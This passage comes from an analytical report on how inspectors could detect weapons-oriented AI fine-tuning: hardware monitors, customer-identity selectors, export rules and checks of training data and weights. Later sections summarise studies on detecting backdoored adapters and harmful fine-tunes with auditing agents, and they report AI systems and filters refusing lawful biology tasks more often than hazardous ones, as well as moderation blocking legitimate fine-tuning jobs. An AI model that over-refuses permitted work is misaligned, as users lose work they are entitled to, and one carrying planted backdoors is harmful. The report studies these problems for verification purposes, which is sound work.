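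A monitor can reduce isolated false alarms by requiring several suspicious windows before it raises an alarm. Kimpson's monitor requires three flagged windows out of five consecutive ones. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate of 2.7 a day per chip. The evidence for this rate is weak because the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours, and Kimpson had less than half an hour of test data from declared text generation.

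Kimpson and colleagues go further and add up the evidence over a whole day. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which the large job is inference. The result is $p$, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. They convert it into a weight,

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

and multiply the weights together as new windows arrive. An ordinary window with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the product. A suspicious one with $p=0.01$ has a weight of 5 and raises it. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, so five windows in a row at $p=0.01$ would be enough from a fresh start.

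For a facility with no large training run, the average weight is about 1, so the product doesn't tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms, close to that limit. It may raise more at real facilities, because something unusual about a site could affect its readings for weeks.

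| Monitor | When it raises an alarm | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---:|
| Telemetry, one chip | Any flagged 30-second window | 88 |
| Current probe, one chip | Three of five windows flagged | 2.7 |
| Facility meter | Any flagged five-minute window | 2.9 |
| Facility meter | Evidence added up over the day | 0.0015 |

The same approach could probably help with single chips. A fine-tuning run of $10^{18}$ FLOP, the median assumed for lawful runs, takes about 42 minutes on one H100 and would fill 83 windows of 30 seconds, which is plenty of evidence to distinguish it from inference. But the extra windows don't help distinguish lawful fine-tuning from weapons work, because they only add evidence that the chip is training.

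### When only a small share of the work is training

Slightly more than half of the windows in Rahman and Tajdari's collection came from training, and the classifier's precision was 97.4 percent. Most real data centres would have a different mix. Suppose that only 1 percent of windows were training, or 10,000 in a million. With the same error rates, the precision would be

$$\frac{0.989\times10{,}000}{0.989\times10{,}000+0.0306\times990{,}000}\approx25\%.$$

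Three-quarters of the flags would then be on chips that were not training anything. Inspectors could reduce these false flags by setting a stricter threshold, but they would also miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a cloud company would want to set a stricter threshold.

Fine-tuning probably takes up much less than that, perhaps 0.04 percent of the world's AI chips. Even if all the other chips did nothing but inference, only about 1.3 percent of flagged windows would come from fine-tuning. That figure includes all fine-tuning, lawful or not, so the share from weapons work would be even smaller.

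### Whether size, method or architecture gives the purpose away

Hardware signals show more than whether a chip is training. A monitor might therefore do better by looking for a physical feature that is more common in weapons-oriented runs.

The evidence is strongest for identifying a model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used telemetry from 3,430 labelled training jobs on a university cluster. With 60 seconds of readings, the best classifier was 93 percent accurate at identifying which of 26 architectures a job used. It was less accurate on readings from the first minute of a job, perhaps because loading data produces similar readings for every model.

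*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for inference. Using two minutes of power and temperature readings, a classifier correctly identified which of four families a language model came from in 89 percent of cases. Within two of the families, the readings also distinguished every model by its number of layers or attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). In both studies the classifier chose from a short list of known models, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one.

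Chaudhuri and colleagues reported this to Nvidia as a security weakness, and Nvidia replied that customers with sensitive work should disable telemetry. An agreement that relied on telemetry would require those customers to leave it on.

Hardware signals also partly reveal a run's size. Memory use roughly indicates how large the model is, and energy use indicates how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for each 16-bit operation on an A100. The energy varies partly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. If the operator is cooperative, a power reading could therefore give the size of a run to within a factor of about two, which is much better than an estimate from chip-hours. But power alone constrains the estimate very little when the operator can't be trusted.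 In the worst case, the paper's bound leaves room for more hidden work than the chip's entire declared capacity.

Hardware signals may also reveal the training method, although neither chip-level study tried to distinguish full fine-tuning from adapter training. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that an adapter's weight update is shorter, and its lower memory use might also be detectable.

None of these features would separate the known military language models from civilian ones. EdgeRunner 20B began as gpt-oss-20b and Salute-LLM as Qwen3-8B, and both base models are among the 17 that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. FitzGerald and colleagues made EdgeRunner 20B by ordinary full fine-tuning with Axolotl, a public software toolkit. A hospital could use the same model, toolkit and settings to train on its discharge notes. The chips would perform essentially the same operations in the same order, because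 the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of tokens and hardly at all on their content. The fine-tuning method wouldn't separate them either, since the hospital triage study by Zhang and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and adapters.

Some weapons work uses a different architecture. The Chinese drone-targeting project, for example, trained an image model, and Tang and colleagues' classifier could distinguish several image networks from language models. Suppose that 40 percent of weapons-oriented runs trained image models, compared with 20 percent of lawful ones. Flagging every image model would give a likelihood ratio of 2, and inspectors would have to review 600,000 lawful runs to find 40 prohibited ones. A rarer architecture might give a higher ratio, but only if weapons developers used it and few civilian developers did. None of the military projects with published details used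 such an architecture.

More sensitive instruments could eventually reveal something about a run's purpose by recovering the content itself. In *Kraken*, Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) inferred model weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that reconstructed users' text from physical signals. A monitor that did this would no longer be content-blind. The Aarau hospital would have the same reason to refuse such a probe as a request for its patient files. A slow meter on the building's power supply would be far less intrusive, but it would probably miss the hospital's fine-tuning runs.

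## Selecting runs by who runs them, on which model and where

The customer's identity is better evidence of a run's purpose than its size or power draw. A weapons laboratory and a hospital can put the same load on the same chips, but they have different owners, contracts and staff. Suppose that organisations on a military list carried out 60 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 0.5 percent of lawful ones. Flagging runs by listed organisations would multiply the odds that a flagged run was weapons-oriented by 120, about five times the increase from the best size threshold. There would still be 250 lawful runs for each weapons-oriented one among those flagged, and inspectors would miss any weapons developer who was not on the list or who worked under another company's name.

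### The customer and its owners

The cloud company holds the identity record for rented chips, and the seller holds it for purchased chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that cloud companies typically collect tax identifiers, bank details and government identity documents, as well as technical traces such as the user's time zone and device language. A company can check the customer's name against a business register and then against a list of military or sanctioned organisations.

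The name on the account may not be enough to identify who is behind a run, because a subsidiary can do its parent's work. US chip export controls therefore cover companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026), a law firm's note on official guidance. Exporters have to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

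A narrower approach starts from the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that suppliers cannot freely export to. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Stakes are added together, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, so a company with two listed parents holding 30 percent each would be restricted. The Bureau also treats smaller stakes and shared managers as warning signs, and it admits that ownership data can be hard to obtain.

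That extension lasted about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027, and until then a listed laboratory's subsidiary is not automatically covered. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to trade talks. China uses its own list similarly. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese government postponed restrictions on 16 listed American organisations for two more months after a round of negotiations. If an arms-control agreement used either list, its coverage would change with each trade deal, so the agreement would need its own list, with published criteria.

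Even a good list will select every run by the organizations on it. If a university is listed for missile research, inspectors will also receive runs from its linguists and medical school. The list will also miss newcomers. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers in CSET's data won only one contract, so a list based on past contracts would often include a supplier only after it had delivered the model.

### What the law requires cloud companies to check

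American duties are a patchwork. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, and that they report any who trained a very large model. Critics objected that this would do little against cyberattacks, would intrude on privacy and would hurt American companies abroad. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still recorded it as a proposal in March 2025. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.)

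Export controls covered selling chips but not renting them out. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated that position in 2014 and narrowed it only on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

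"Significant" means a lot more than fine-tuning needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' maximum speed. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about

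$$12{,}000{,}000\times\frac{50{,}000}{790{,}000{,}000}\approx760\ \text{chips}.$$

A data centre could therefore rent 700 chips to Chinese companies without triggering this rule. At $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second each, those chips could complete about 240 runs a day of $10^{20}$ FLOP, the median assumed earlier for weapons-oriented runs.

Congress has considered going further. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the cloud. The bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing it would require more identity checks. The think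 tank IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce.

An American rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip licences conditional on the Chinese recipient screening its own remote users. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to collect real names for services such as internet access and online publishing, and large Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. A foreign inspector would need the Chinese government's cooperation to use those records.

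The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI, not those that rent out chips. European data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, enough to power about 500 H100s, must report their energy use and data traffic. These reports would help an inspector find a data centre but not identify its customers.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that governments should make cloud companies keep records for regulators, as they already do with banks and airlines. If a dangerous model were found, investigators could trace it to the customer who trained it. Regulators could also see which organisations were using large amounts of computing power. Keeping records requires no judgement from the cloud company, which mostly stores what it already collects. The company could give regulators general usage figures on request and keep the details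 confidential unless investigators needed them.

Under the proposal, cloud companies could also ask a customer to explain unusual activity, as a bank asks about an odd payment, and tell the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They would need common standards for sharing information, because otherwise a customer could split its work among several companies.

The argument is strong for tracing a known weapons model back to its maker, but weaker for finding an unknown one among millions of small runs. The paper is about frontier AI and considers identity checks feasible partly because few customers train at that scale. A cloud company could commission an intelligence report on who really controls each of those customers. But a median lawful fine-tuning run costs about $1.40 in chip time, so nobody would pay for such a report to confirm that it was lawful.

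### Declared purpose

Inspectors could ask customers what each run is for, and the cloud company or a public registry would keep the answers. Without reading the training data, a reviewer could compare each answer with the customer's known business, its contracts and the hardware signals.

Flagging runs whose users declare a sensitive purpose can be worse than useless on its own, because it catches honest users and misses those who lie. A toxicologist would truthfully declare that a model predicts which molecules are poisonous, while a chemical weapons programme would claim to be working on pesticides. If 2 percent of lawful users and 1 percent of weapons developers declared a sensitive purpose, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and a flag would halve the odds that a run was for weapons development.

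A declaration is more useful as a claim that later evidence can contradict. If an agreement made false declarations an offence, and inspectors found that a declared "traffic survey" was really work for a targeting contract, they could prove the false declaration much more easily than the model's purpose.

Rules based on what a supplier knows about the purpose have a similar weakness. According to Kharon's description of the Bureau's May 2025 policy statement, that knowledge can come from public information or from facts the customer provides. A supplier that asks few questions has fewer facts to act on, unless the law also requires it to ask. The November 2026 rule requires checks on ownership, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A company with both a shopping site and a defence subsidiary would have an obvious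 reason to say its computing was for the shopping site.

### Site

Landlords, electricity suppliers, chip sellers and data-centre operators have records of where chips are, and inspectors can compare these records with satellite images and customs papers. A rule that flags chips on military bases would catch medical-records systems, such as the one the PLA sought in July 2026, along with any targeting models. It would miss contractors who work in ordinary offices.

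The November rule also selects by country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Selecting by country may be sensible for preventing smuggling, but a run's location is very weak evidence that the run is connected with weapons, since most people who fine-tune models in Singapore or São Paulo have no such connection.

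Location is also less useful for selecting runs when customers rent chips remotely, because the user may be in a different country from the data centre. The rule partly deals with this by taking into account where the customer is headquartered. As Morrison Foerster explain, it also counts networked data centres as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

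### Base model

The base model could be good evidence of a few kinds of weapons work. But outside the training services, inspectors would depend on customers' declarations or on download records. Those records show who downloaded a model but not who later trained it, because anyone can copy an open model, rename it and pass it on.

Export licences could have provided another record. In January 2025 the Bureau issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some models' weights, but it never enforced the rule and formally removed that control in November 2026.

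The most promising models to flag runs by are those trained on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set special reporting rules for them. Flagging every run that starts from such a model would catch vaccine developers, plant breeders and university biologists, but miss EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM, whose makers started from general language models.

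Suppose that 1 percent of lawful runs, or 30,000, start from biological models. Suppose also that five of the 100 weapons-oriented runs concern biological weapons, and that four of those five, but none of the other 95, start from such a model. The selector then detects 4 percent of all weapons-oriented runs, with a likelihood ratio of only 4. For biological weapons alone, it detects 80 percent of runs, with a ratio of 80. These higher figures may justify closer review despite 7,500 false flags for each true one, because one missed run could do so much harm. But a general language model can also help with biology, and a rule based on this selector would give developers a reason to use one instead.

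### Contracts and staff

Military tenders, company accounts and research papers can link an organisation to weapons work even if no official list includes it. Armies and companies publish some of these records themselves, and inspectors can check them without the cloud company's help. ChatBIT's makers, for example, listed their affiliation with the Academy of Military Science in their paper.

A recent contract for drone targeting is much better evidence than a contract for office software, so inspectors would need to read the contract notices rather than count them. Inspectors would still miss classified contracts and an army's in-house work.

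Staff records are more troublesome. An employer knows where its engineers used to work, and outsiders can reconstruct some careers from papers and professional profiles. But former soldiers often take civilian jobs, and graduates of military universities may spend their careers on medical imaging. Selecting runs by personal history would put many of these people under suspicion while missing a weapons project staffed by software engineers with no military background. It seems best to use staff links only to decide which organisation to ask about first, once other evidence has raised a concern.

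### When two selectors overlap

The figures in this example are assumed. Listed organisations carry out 60 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 0.5 percent of lawful ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.60}{0.005}=120.$$

With 100 weapons-oriented runs and 3 million lawful ones, the list produces 60 true flags and 15,000 false ones, a precision of 0.4 percent. The false-positive rate of 0.5 percent is at least plausible. If the list contained the 1,560 organisations that CSET found with PLA contracts, fewer than ten lawful runs from each would add up to 15,000.

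Now add a second selector that flags organisations with recent military contracts. On its own, it flags 50 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 0.5 percent of lawful ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. It is tempting to multiply the two ratios:

$$120\times100=12{,}000.$$

Prior odds of 1 to 30,000 would rise to 0.4 to 1, a precision of 29 percent. Inspectors would have only 105 runs to review, 30 of them weapons-oriented.

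The multiplication works only if the selectors are independent among weapons-oriented runs and also among lawful ones. Here that is very unlikely, because organisations often get onto a military list by winning military contracts. Suppose that 60 percent of the lawful runs by listed organisations also have a contract link, instead of 0.5 percent, and that 75 percent of their weapons-oriented runs do. The correct calculation uses the second selector's rates among runs that the list has already flagged:

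$$\frac{0.60}{0.005}\times\frac{0.75}{0.60}=120\times1.25=150.$$

Inspectors would then have 45 true flags and 9,000 false ones. The contract selector has a ratio of 100 on its own but adds a factor of only 1.25, because the list already contained most of the information it provides.

A much weaker selector can add more if it uses different evidence. In the earlier example, flagging image models picked out 40 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 20 percent of lawful ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If those shares also hold among listed organisations, combining the two selectors gives a ratio of 240.

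| Selector used with the list | Ratio alone | True flags | False flags | Combined ratio | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 60 | 15,000 | 120 | 0.4% |
| Military contracts, if independent | 100 | 30 | 75 | 12,000 | 29% |
| Military contracts, with overlap | 100 | 45 | 9,000 | 150 | 0.5% |
| Image models, if independent | 2 | 24 | 3,000 | 240 | 0.8% |

Requiring both flags always reduces the number of prohibited runs detected. The image-model rule discards 36 of the 60 weapons-oriented runs that the list found. Inspectors could instead review every run that either the list or the contract selector flags. They would then review 65 prohibited runs and 21,000 lawful ones, which is five more prohibited runs and 6,000 more lawful ones than with the list alone.

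The overlap would be fairly easy to measure among lawful runs, given a few thousand examples, but very hard to measure among weapons-oriented runs, because inspectors would have so few confirmed cases. A cautious designer would therefore assume that selectors based on ownership, contracts and military lists mostly pick out the same runs.

### Reviewing organisations instead of runs

Identity selectors flag organisations, so it makes little sense to treat each of their runs as a new case. If the 15,060 flagged runs came from 1,500 listed organisations, inspectors could review each one once a year and have a tenth as many cases. They could examine each organisation's contracts, purchases and research programme together, and would not have to relearn what a laboratory does for each of its trial runs.

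Reviewing organisations instead of runs could raise or lower precision. If each weapons project took three runs and belonged to a different organisation, the 60 weapons-oriented runs would come from 20 organisations. That is 1.3 percent of the organisations reviewed, whereas 0.4 percent of flagged runs are weapons-oriented. If each project took 40 runs, as EdgeRunner's did, they would come from only one or two organisations, or about 0.1 percent. Most of the benefit would come from having fewer cases to review, and it would disappear if reviewing an organisation took ten times as long as reviewing a run.

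Large organisations need different treatment from small ones. If a selector has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each lawful run, independently of the others, a university with 300 lawful runs a year has a 95 percent chance of at least one flag. If one flag triggered a review, inspectors would visit nearly every large university and most big companies each year. They would do better to look for more flags than expected for an organisation's size, or for a cluster in one department.

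The opposite mistake is to clear an organisation and then assume that all its runs are lawful. A university with thousands of civilian runs could also have one weapons project. Inspectors and the university would have to agree on which laboratories, accounts and chips the clearance covers, and on what changes the university must report.

An agreement would also have to define what counts as one organisation. If it counted only the legal entity that signed the cloud contract, a weapons developer could set up a new company for each project. Grouping everything under its ultimate owner would put a conglomerate's shopping site and its drone factory in the same organisation. The suspended American ownership rule is a reasonable way to link companies, but inspectors would still need to review their divisions separately.

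### Nationality, front companies and uncooperative states

The country where a company has its headquarters is the easiest identity selector to apply and also the easiest to abuse. Suppose companies from one country carried out half of all weapons-oriented runs and a quarter of lawful ones. Flagging every run by that country's companies would give a likelihood ratio of 2, with 50 true flags among 750,000 false ones. There is a strong objection that this is discriminatory, and inspectors would lose little useful evidence by accepting it.

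Defenders of broad controls reply that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" leaves no clear line between its companies and its army. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a 2022 analysis from the think tank CSIS, argues that export controls therefore can't effectively target the military alone. That is a reason to deny chips to a whole industry if the aim is to slow it down, but it doesn't help an inspector choose among that industry's runs. If any Chinese company might work for the army, knowing that a company is Chinese doesn't show whether it does. A fairer rule would apply the same test in every country, such as whether an organisation has had a weapons contract in the past five years, which would put American defence companies on the list too, and would let organisations appeal.

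Front companies are harder to deal with. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, gained access to restricted Nvidia chips by renting them through third parties. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Payments can be traced, and checks on beneficial owners would expose careless fronts. But evasion would make a larger share of a list's flags false. If half of the listed weapons developers' runs moved to front companies, true flags would fall from 60 to 30, while the 15,000 false flags would remain because lawful users have no reason to hide.

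Fine-tuning on privately owned chips doesn't involve a cloud company at all. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s could have fine-tuned models on them for years without opening a cloud account. Sales records can identify the first owner, and an agreement could require owners to register resales of data-centre chips. Consumer graphics cards, which can also train adapters for small models, would be much harder to track. A register of data-centre chips would list the Aarau hospital as the owner of some, but wouldn't show what it did with them.

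A state can do more to hide its own weapons programme than any private company could. It controls the business register, can classify the contracts and can order its cloud companies to keep quiet. Inspectors could ask for random visits and other governments could contribute intelligence, but neither would make the state's own records trustworthy. The most useful evidence would be outside the state's control, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales records or a foreign cloud company's bills. A country that made its own chips and ran its own data centres would leave very little such evidence.

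## What reading the content adds

Only the training data and the finished model could distinguish EdgeRunner 20B from a hospital's model made with the same tools. An expert who opened EdgeRunner's training files would find military manuals within minutes. But if a thorough reading took one day per run, 3 million runs would occupy about 14,000 experts full time, so software would have to do most of the reading. In the most relevant published test, an automated auditor caught 56 percent of harmful fine-tunes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of benign ones. In the illustrative case, those rates would produce 56 true flags and 30,000 false ones, compared with 60 and 15,000 from the assumed list of military organisations.

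### Checking the training data

A data check scores each training example or the whole training set. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on eight models they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers and five they had fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering in Kashmiri. The agent audited each model 20 times and rated its risk from 0 to 10. Given only the training data, it caught 23.1 percent of the harmful fine-tunes at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 43.1 percent at 5 percent. The test was deliberately hard, since OpenAI's own checks had passed all eight harmful models. The agent would probably spot plain military manuals more easily.

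Checks made for one kind of weapon can do much better in tests. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. In a test on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

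That zero is weak evidence, because FedScoop puts the number of test prompts at just over 300. Anthropic gives the overall accuracy as 96.2 percent, and with no false positives, every error must have been a missed concerning prompt. The share of prompts that were concerning was therefore

$$\frac{1-0.962}{1-0.948}\approx0.73,$$

which leaves only about 80 benign ones. By the 3/n rule, the real false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7 percent, or 110,000 false flags among 3 million lawful runs. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reads several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

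Error rates in biology vary widely with the checking model. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how well five language models told stand-ins for toxins from harmless proteins. DeepSeek-v4-flash detected 78 percent of the toxins and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the harmless proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged none and detected 38 percent of the toxins, but that detection rate covers only 29 toxins because the test excluded cases where a model declined to answer or failed. If 30,000 lawful runs a year start from biological models, as assumed earlier, an 18 percent error rate would produce about 5,500 false flags from those runs alone.

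Specialised filters make fewer mistakes than general ones. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a filter built for biology blocked 1.0 percent of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while Llama Guard, Meta's general safety filter, blocked 11.3 percent. Some developers accept more errors on purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filters that removed risky biology from a model's pre-training data and were designed to remove too much rather than too little. The paper says the filters probably have high false-positive rates, and they wrongly removed a document about monitoring droughts.

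Even a low error rate per example adds up over a whole training set. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of examples would flag about ten of the 1,028 chemotherapy cases in the Aarau hospital's data. Almost every set of that size would contain at least one flagged example, so the inspectors would also need a rule for how many flagged examples are enough to flag a run.

### Testing the finished model

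Testing a model takes only a set of questions and access to the model. A person or a second model then scores the answers. On its own, testing worked worse than reading the data. When Egler and colleagues' agent could only ask the tuned model and the original its own questions, it caught 1.4 percent of harmful fine-tunes at a 1 percent false-positive rate. A standard test of 330 harmful requests raised that to 19.4 percent.

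The agent did best when it could use the data to decide what to ask. With the data, both models and every tool, it caught 56.2 percent of harmful fine-tunes. In another version, ten agents each ran an audit and an eleventh reviewed their reports. Using only the data and questions to the models, this version caught 49.4 percent with no false positives. But all the benign audits were of the same five models, so they are very weak evidence of how the agent would treat 3 million varied lawful runs.

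An audit that used the data and put questions to the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Auditing 3 million runs would cost about $3 million a year, or at least $30 million with ten audits each. But the median lawful run uses only about $1.40 of chip time, so even one audit would add 70 percent to its cost. The auditing agent ran on a model from 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

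*AuditBench* (2026) tests a related skill, naming a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. Access to a model's internals raised the agents' success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models where it helped. Tools that only questioned the model did even better. This is encouraging for inspectors, because a developer can let them question a model without handing over its weights. However, the benchmark gives no false-positive rate.

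A test for weapons knowledge would also have to account for the base model. EdgeRunner 20B roughly matched GPT-5 on military questions, so a test that flagged any model with a high score would flag unmodified GPT-5 too. A better measure is how much the fine-tuning improved the score, though even that would flag a model fine-tuned for medicine if the questions were about battlefield injuries.

### Comparing the model with its base

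If inspectors have the weights of both the base model and the finished model, they can subtract the first from the second, and the difference contains everything the run changed. An adapter is already such a difference. Inspectors can study the difference without seeing any training data.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) searched adapters' weights for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular phrase. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing how large and how concentrated its changes were. For each of three model families, a simple classifier then correctly sorted all 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters. With only 50 benign adapters per family, the real false-positive rate for any one family could still be 6 percent.

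Changes in training settings can also cause false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight check that at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both errors. Legitimate runs use very many different settings, and six clean models can cover only a few of them.

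For a weapons ban, it would be more useful to know what a model had learned than whether it had a backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) could partly read this from the weights, and found signs that popular public models had been trained on mathematics, emoji and instructions for the image generator Midjourney. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the best method tested put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten guesses in 11 of 12 settings. A similar method might one day turn up words such as "warhead", but nobody knows yet how often it would do so for a lawful model.

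A third method compares internal activity. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) fed the same 10 to 30 prompts to a base model and its fine-tuned version and compared the numbers passing through a middle layer, after filtering out changes of style. The method detected harmful medical advice even when it made up only 1 percent of the training data, and did not flag harmless fine-tuning on a legal theme. Parekh derives a false-positive rate below 2.5 percent from the threshold's position on an assumed bell curve. The model in the main experiments had half a billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as Salute-LLM.

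The next table applies the measured rates to 100 weapons-oriented runs and 3 million lawful ones.

| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, training data only | 23.1% | 1% | 23 | 30,000 | 0.08% |
| Agent, standard test of the model only | 19.4% | 1% | 19 | 30,000 | 0.06% |
| Agent, all tools | 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 30,000 | 0.19% |
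| Internal activity | 100% | 2.5% | 100 | 75,000 | 0.13% |
| Adapter weights | 100% | up to 6% | 100 | up to 180,000 | 0.06% or more |

These precisions are no better than those of the stronger content-blind selectors, although the rates here were measured and those for the military list were assumed. A content check would be far more useful on a small group of runs that other evidence had already flagged.

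The detection rates might not apply to weapons work. These studies looked for backdoors, harmful advice and models that had lost their safety training. A model that openly answers questions about artillery may show none of these. Its training data would be easier to recognise, but its weights might look like those of any other well-made fine-tune.

### Data that serve both purposes

Better software would remove some of these errors, but civilian and weapons projects often need the same data. Vaccine researchers study how a virus infects cells and escapes the immune system, and someone trying to make the virus more dangerous would study the same things. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the knowledge that has sped up useful research could also help malicious users.

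*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems handle this overlap. It used 61 tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. One lawful task was to design proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development, while one hazardous task was to produce a protein toxin. Both involved ordinary laboratory methods for making proteins.

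Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of the lawful tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused lawful tasks more often than hazardous ones, so a refusal had a likelihood ratio below 1. Most refusals came from filters triggered by words such as "pathogen" before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the lawful tasks, and the model refused only another 4 percent. These were requests to finished models, but a filter that scans training examples for suspicious words would probably make the same mistakes.

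The overlap extends well beyond biology. A pesticide company may train a model on which compounds are poisonous and how to produce them in bulk. Security firms collect examples of flawed code to train models to find and repair the flaws, but the same examples could train a model to exploit them. A model trained on an army's spare-parts catalogue could help order brake pads for ambulances or keep missile launchers in service.

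Egler and colleagues' benign models included two such cases. Their agent gave high risk scores to a model trained on proteins involved in disease, because it mistook the training data for false medical information. It also treated a model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes as suspicious. In other cases the agent's suspicion had some basis, because ordinary fine-tuning had unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. A provider would want to know about that, but an inspector looking for weapons work would count it as a false positive.

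Suppose that one lawful run in 10,000, or 300 a year, uses data that no expert could distinguish from weapons data. To catch the 100 weapons-oriented runs, an inspector who never made an avoidable mistake would still have to flag those 300 as well. Precision would be 25 percent, so three-quarters of the flagged owners would be innocent, though this is far better than any content-blind selector could manage alone.

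### Lawful jobs that providers have stopped

Companies that sell fine-tuning already check their customers' data and models, and customers complain when a check stops their work. Some of these stops were software errors. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and that new jobs should work. The customer's data did not cause the failure, so such a case is not evidence of how well software can judge content.

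Other stops look like misjudgements. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic training a model to classify political discourse reported that OpenAI had rejected the data, which contained some crude language, for breaking its usage policies. The academic then tried a public collection of political tweets that researchers use as a benchmark, and OpenAI rejected that too. Almost three weeks after asking for an exception, the academic had received no reply. Another customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that OpenAI's public moderation tool had marked as harmful, but the job still failed.

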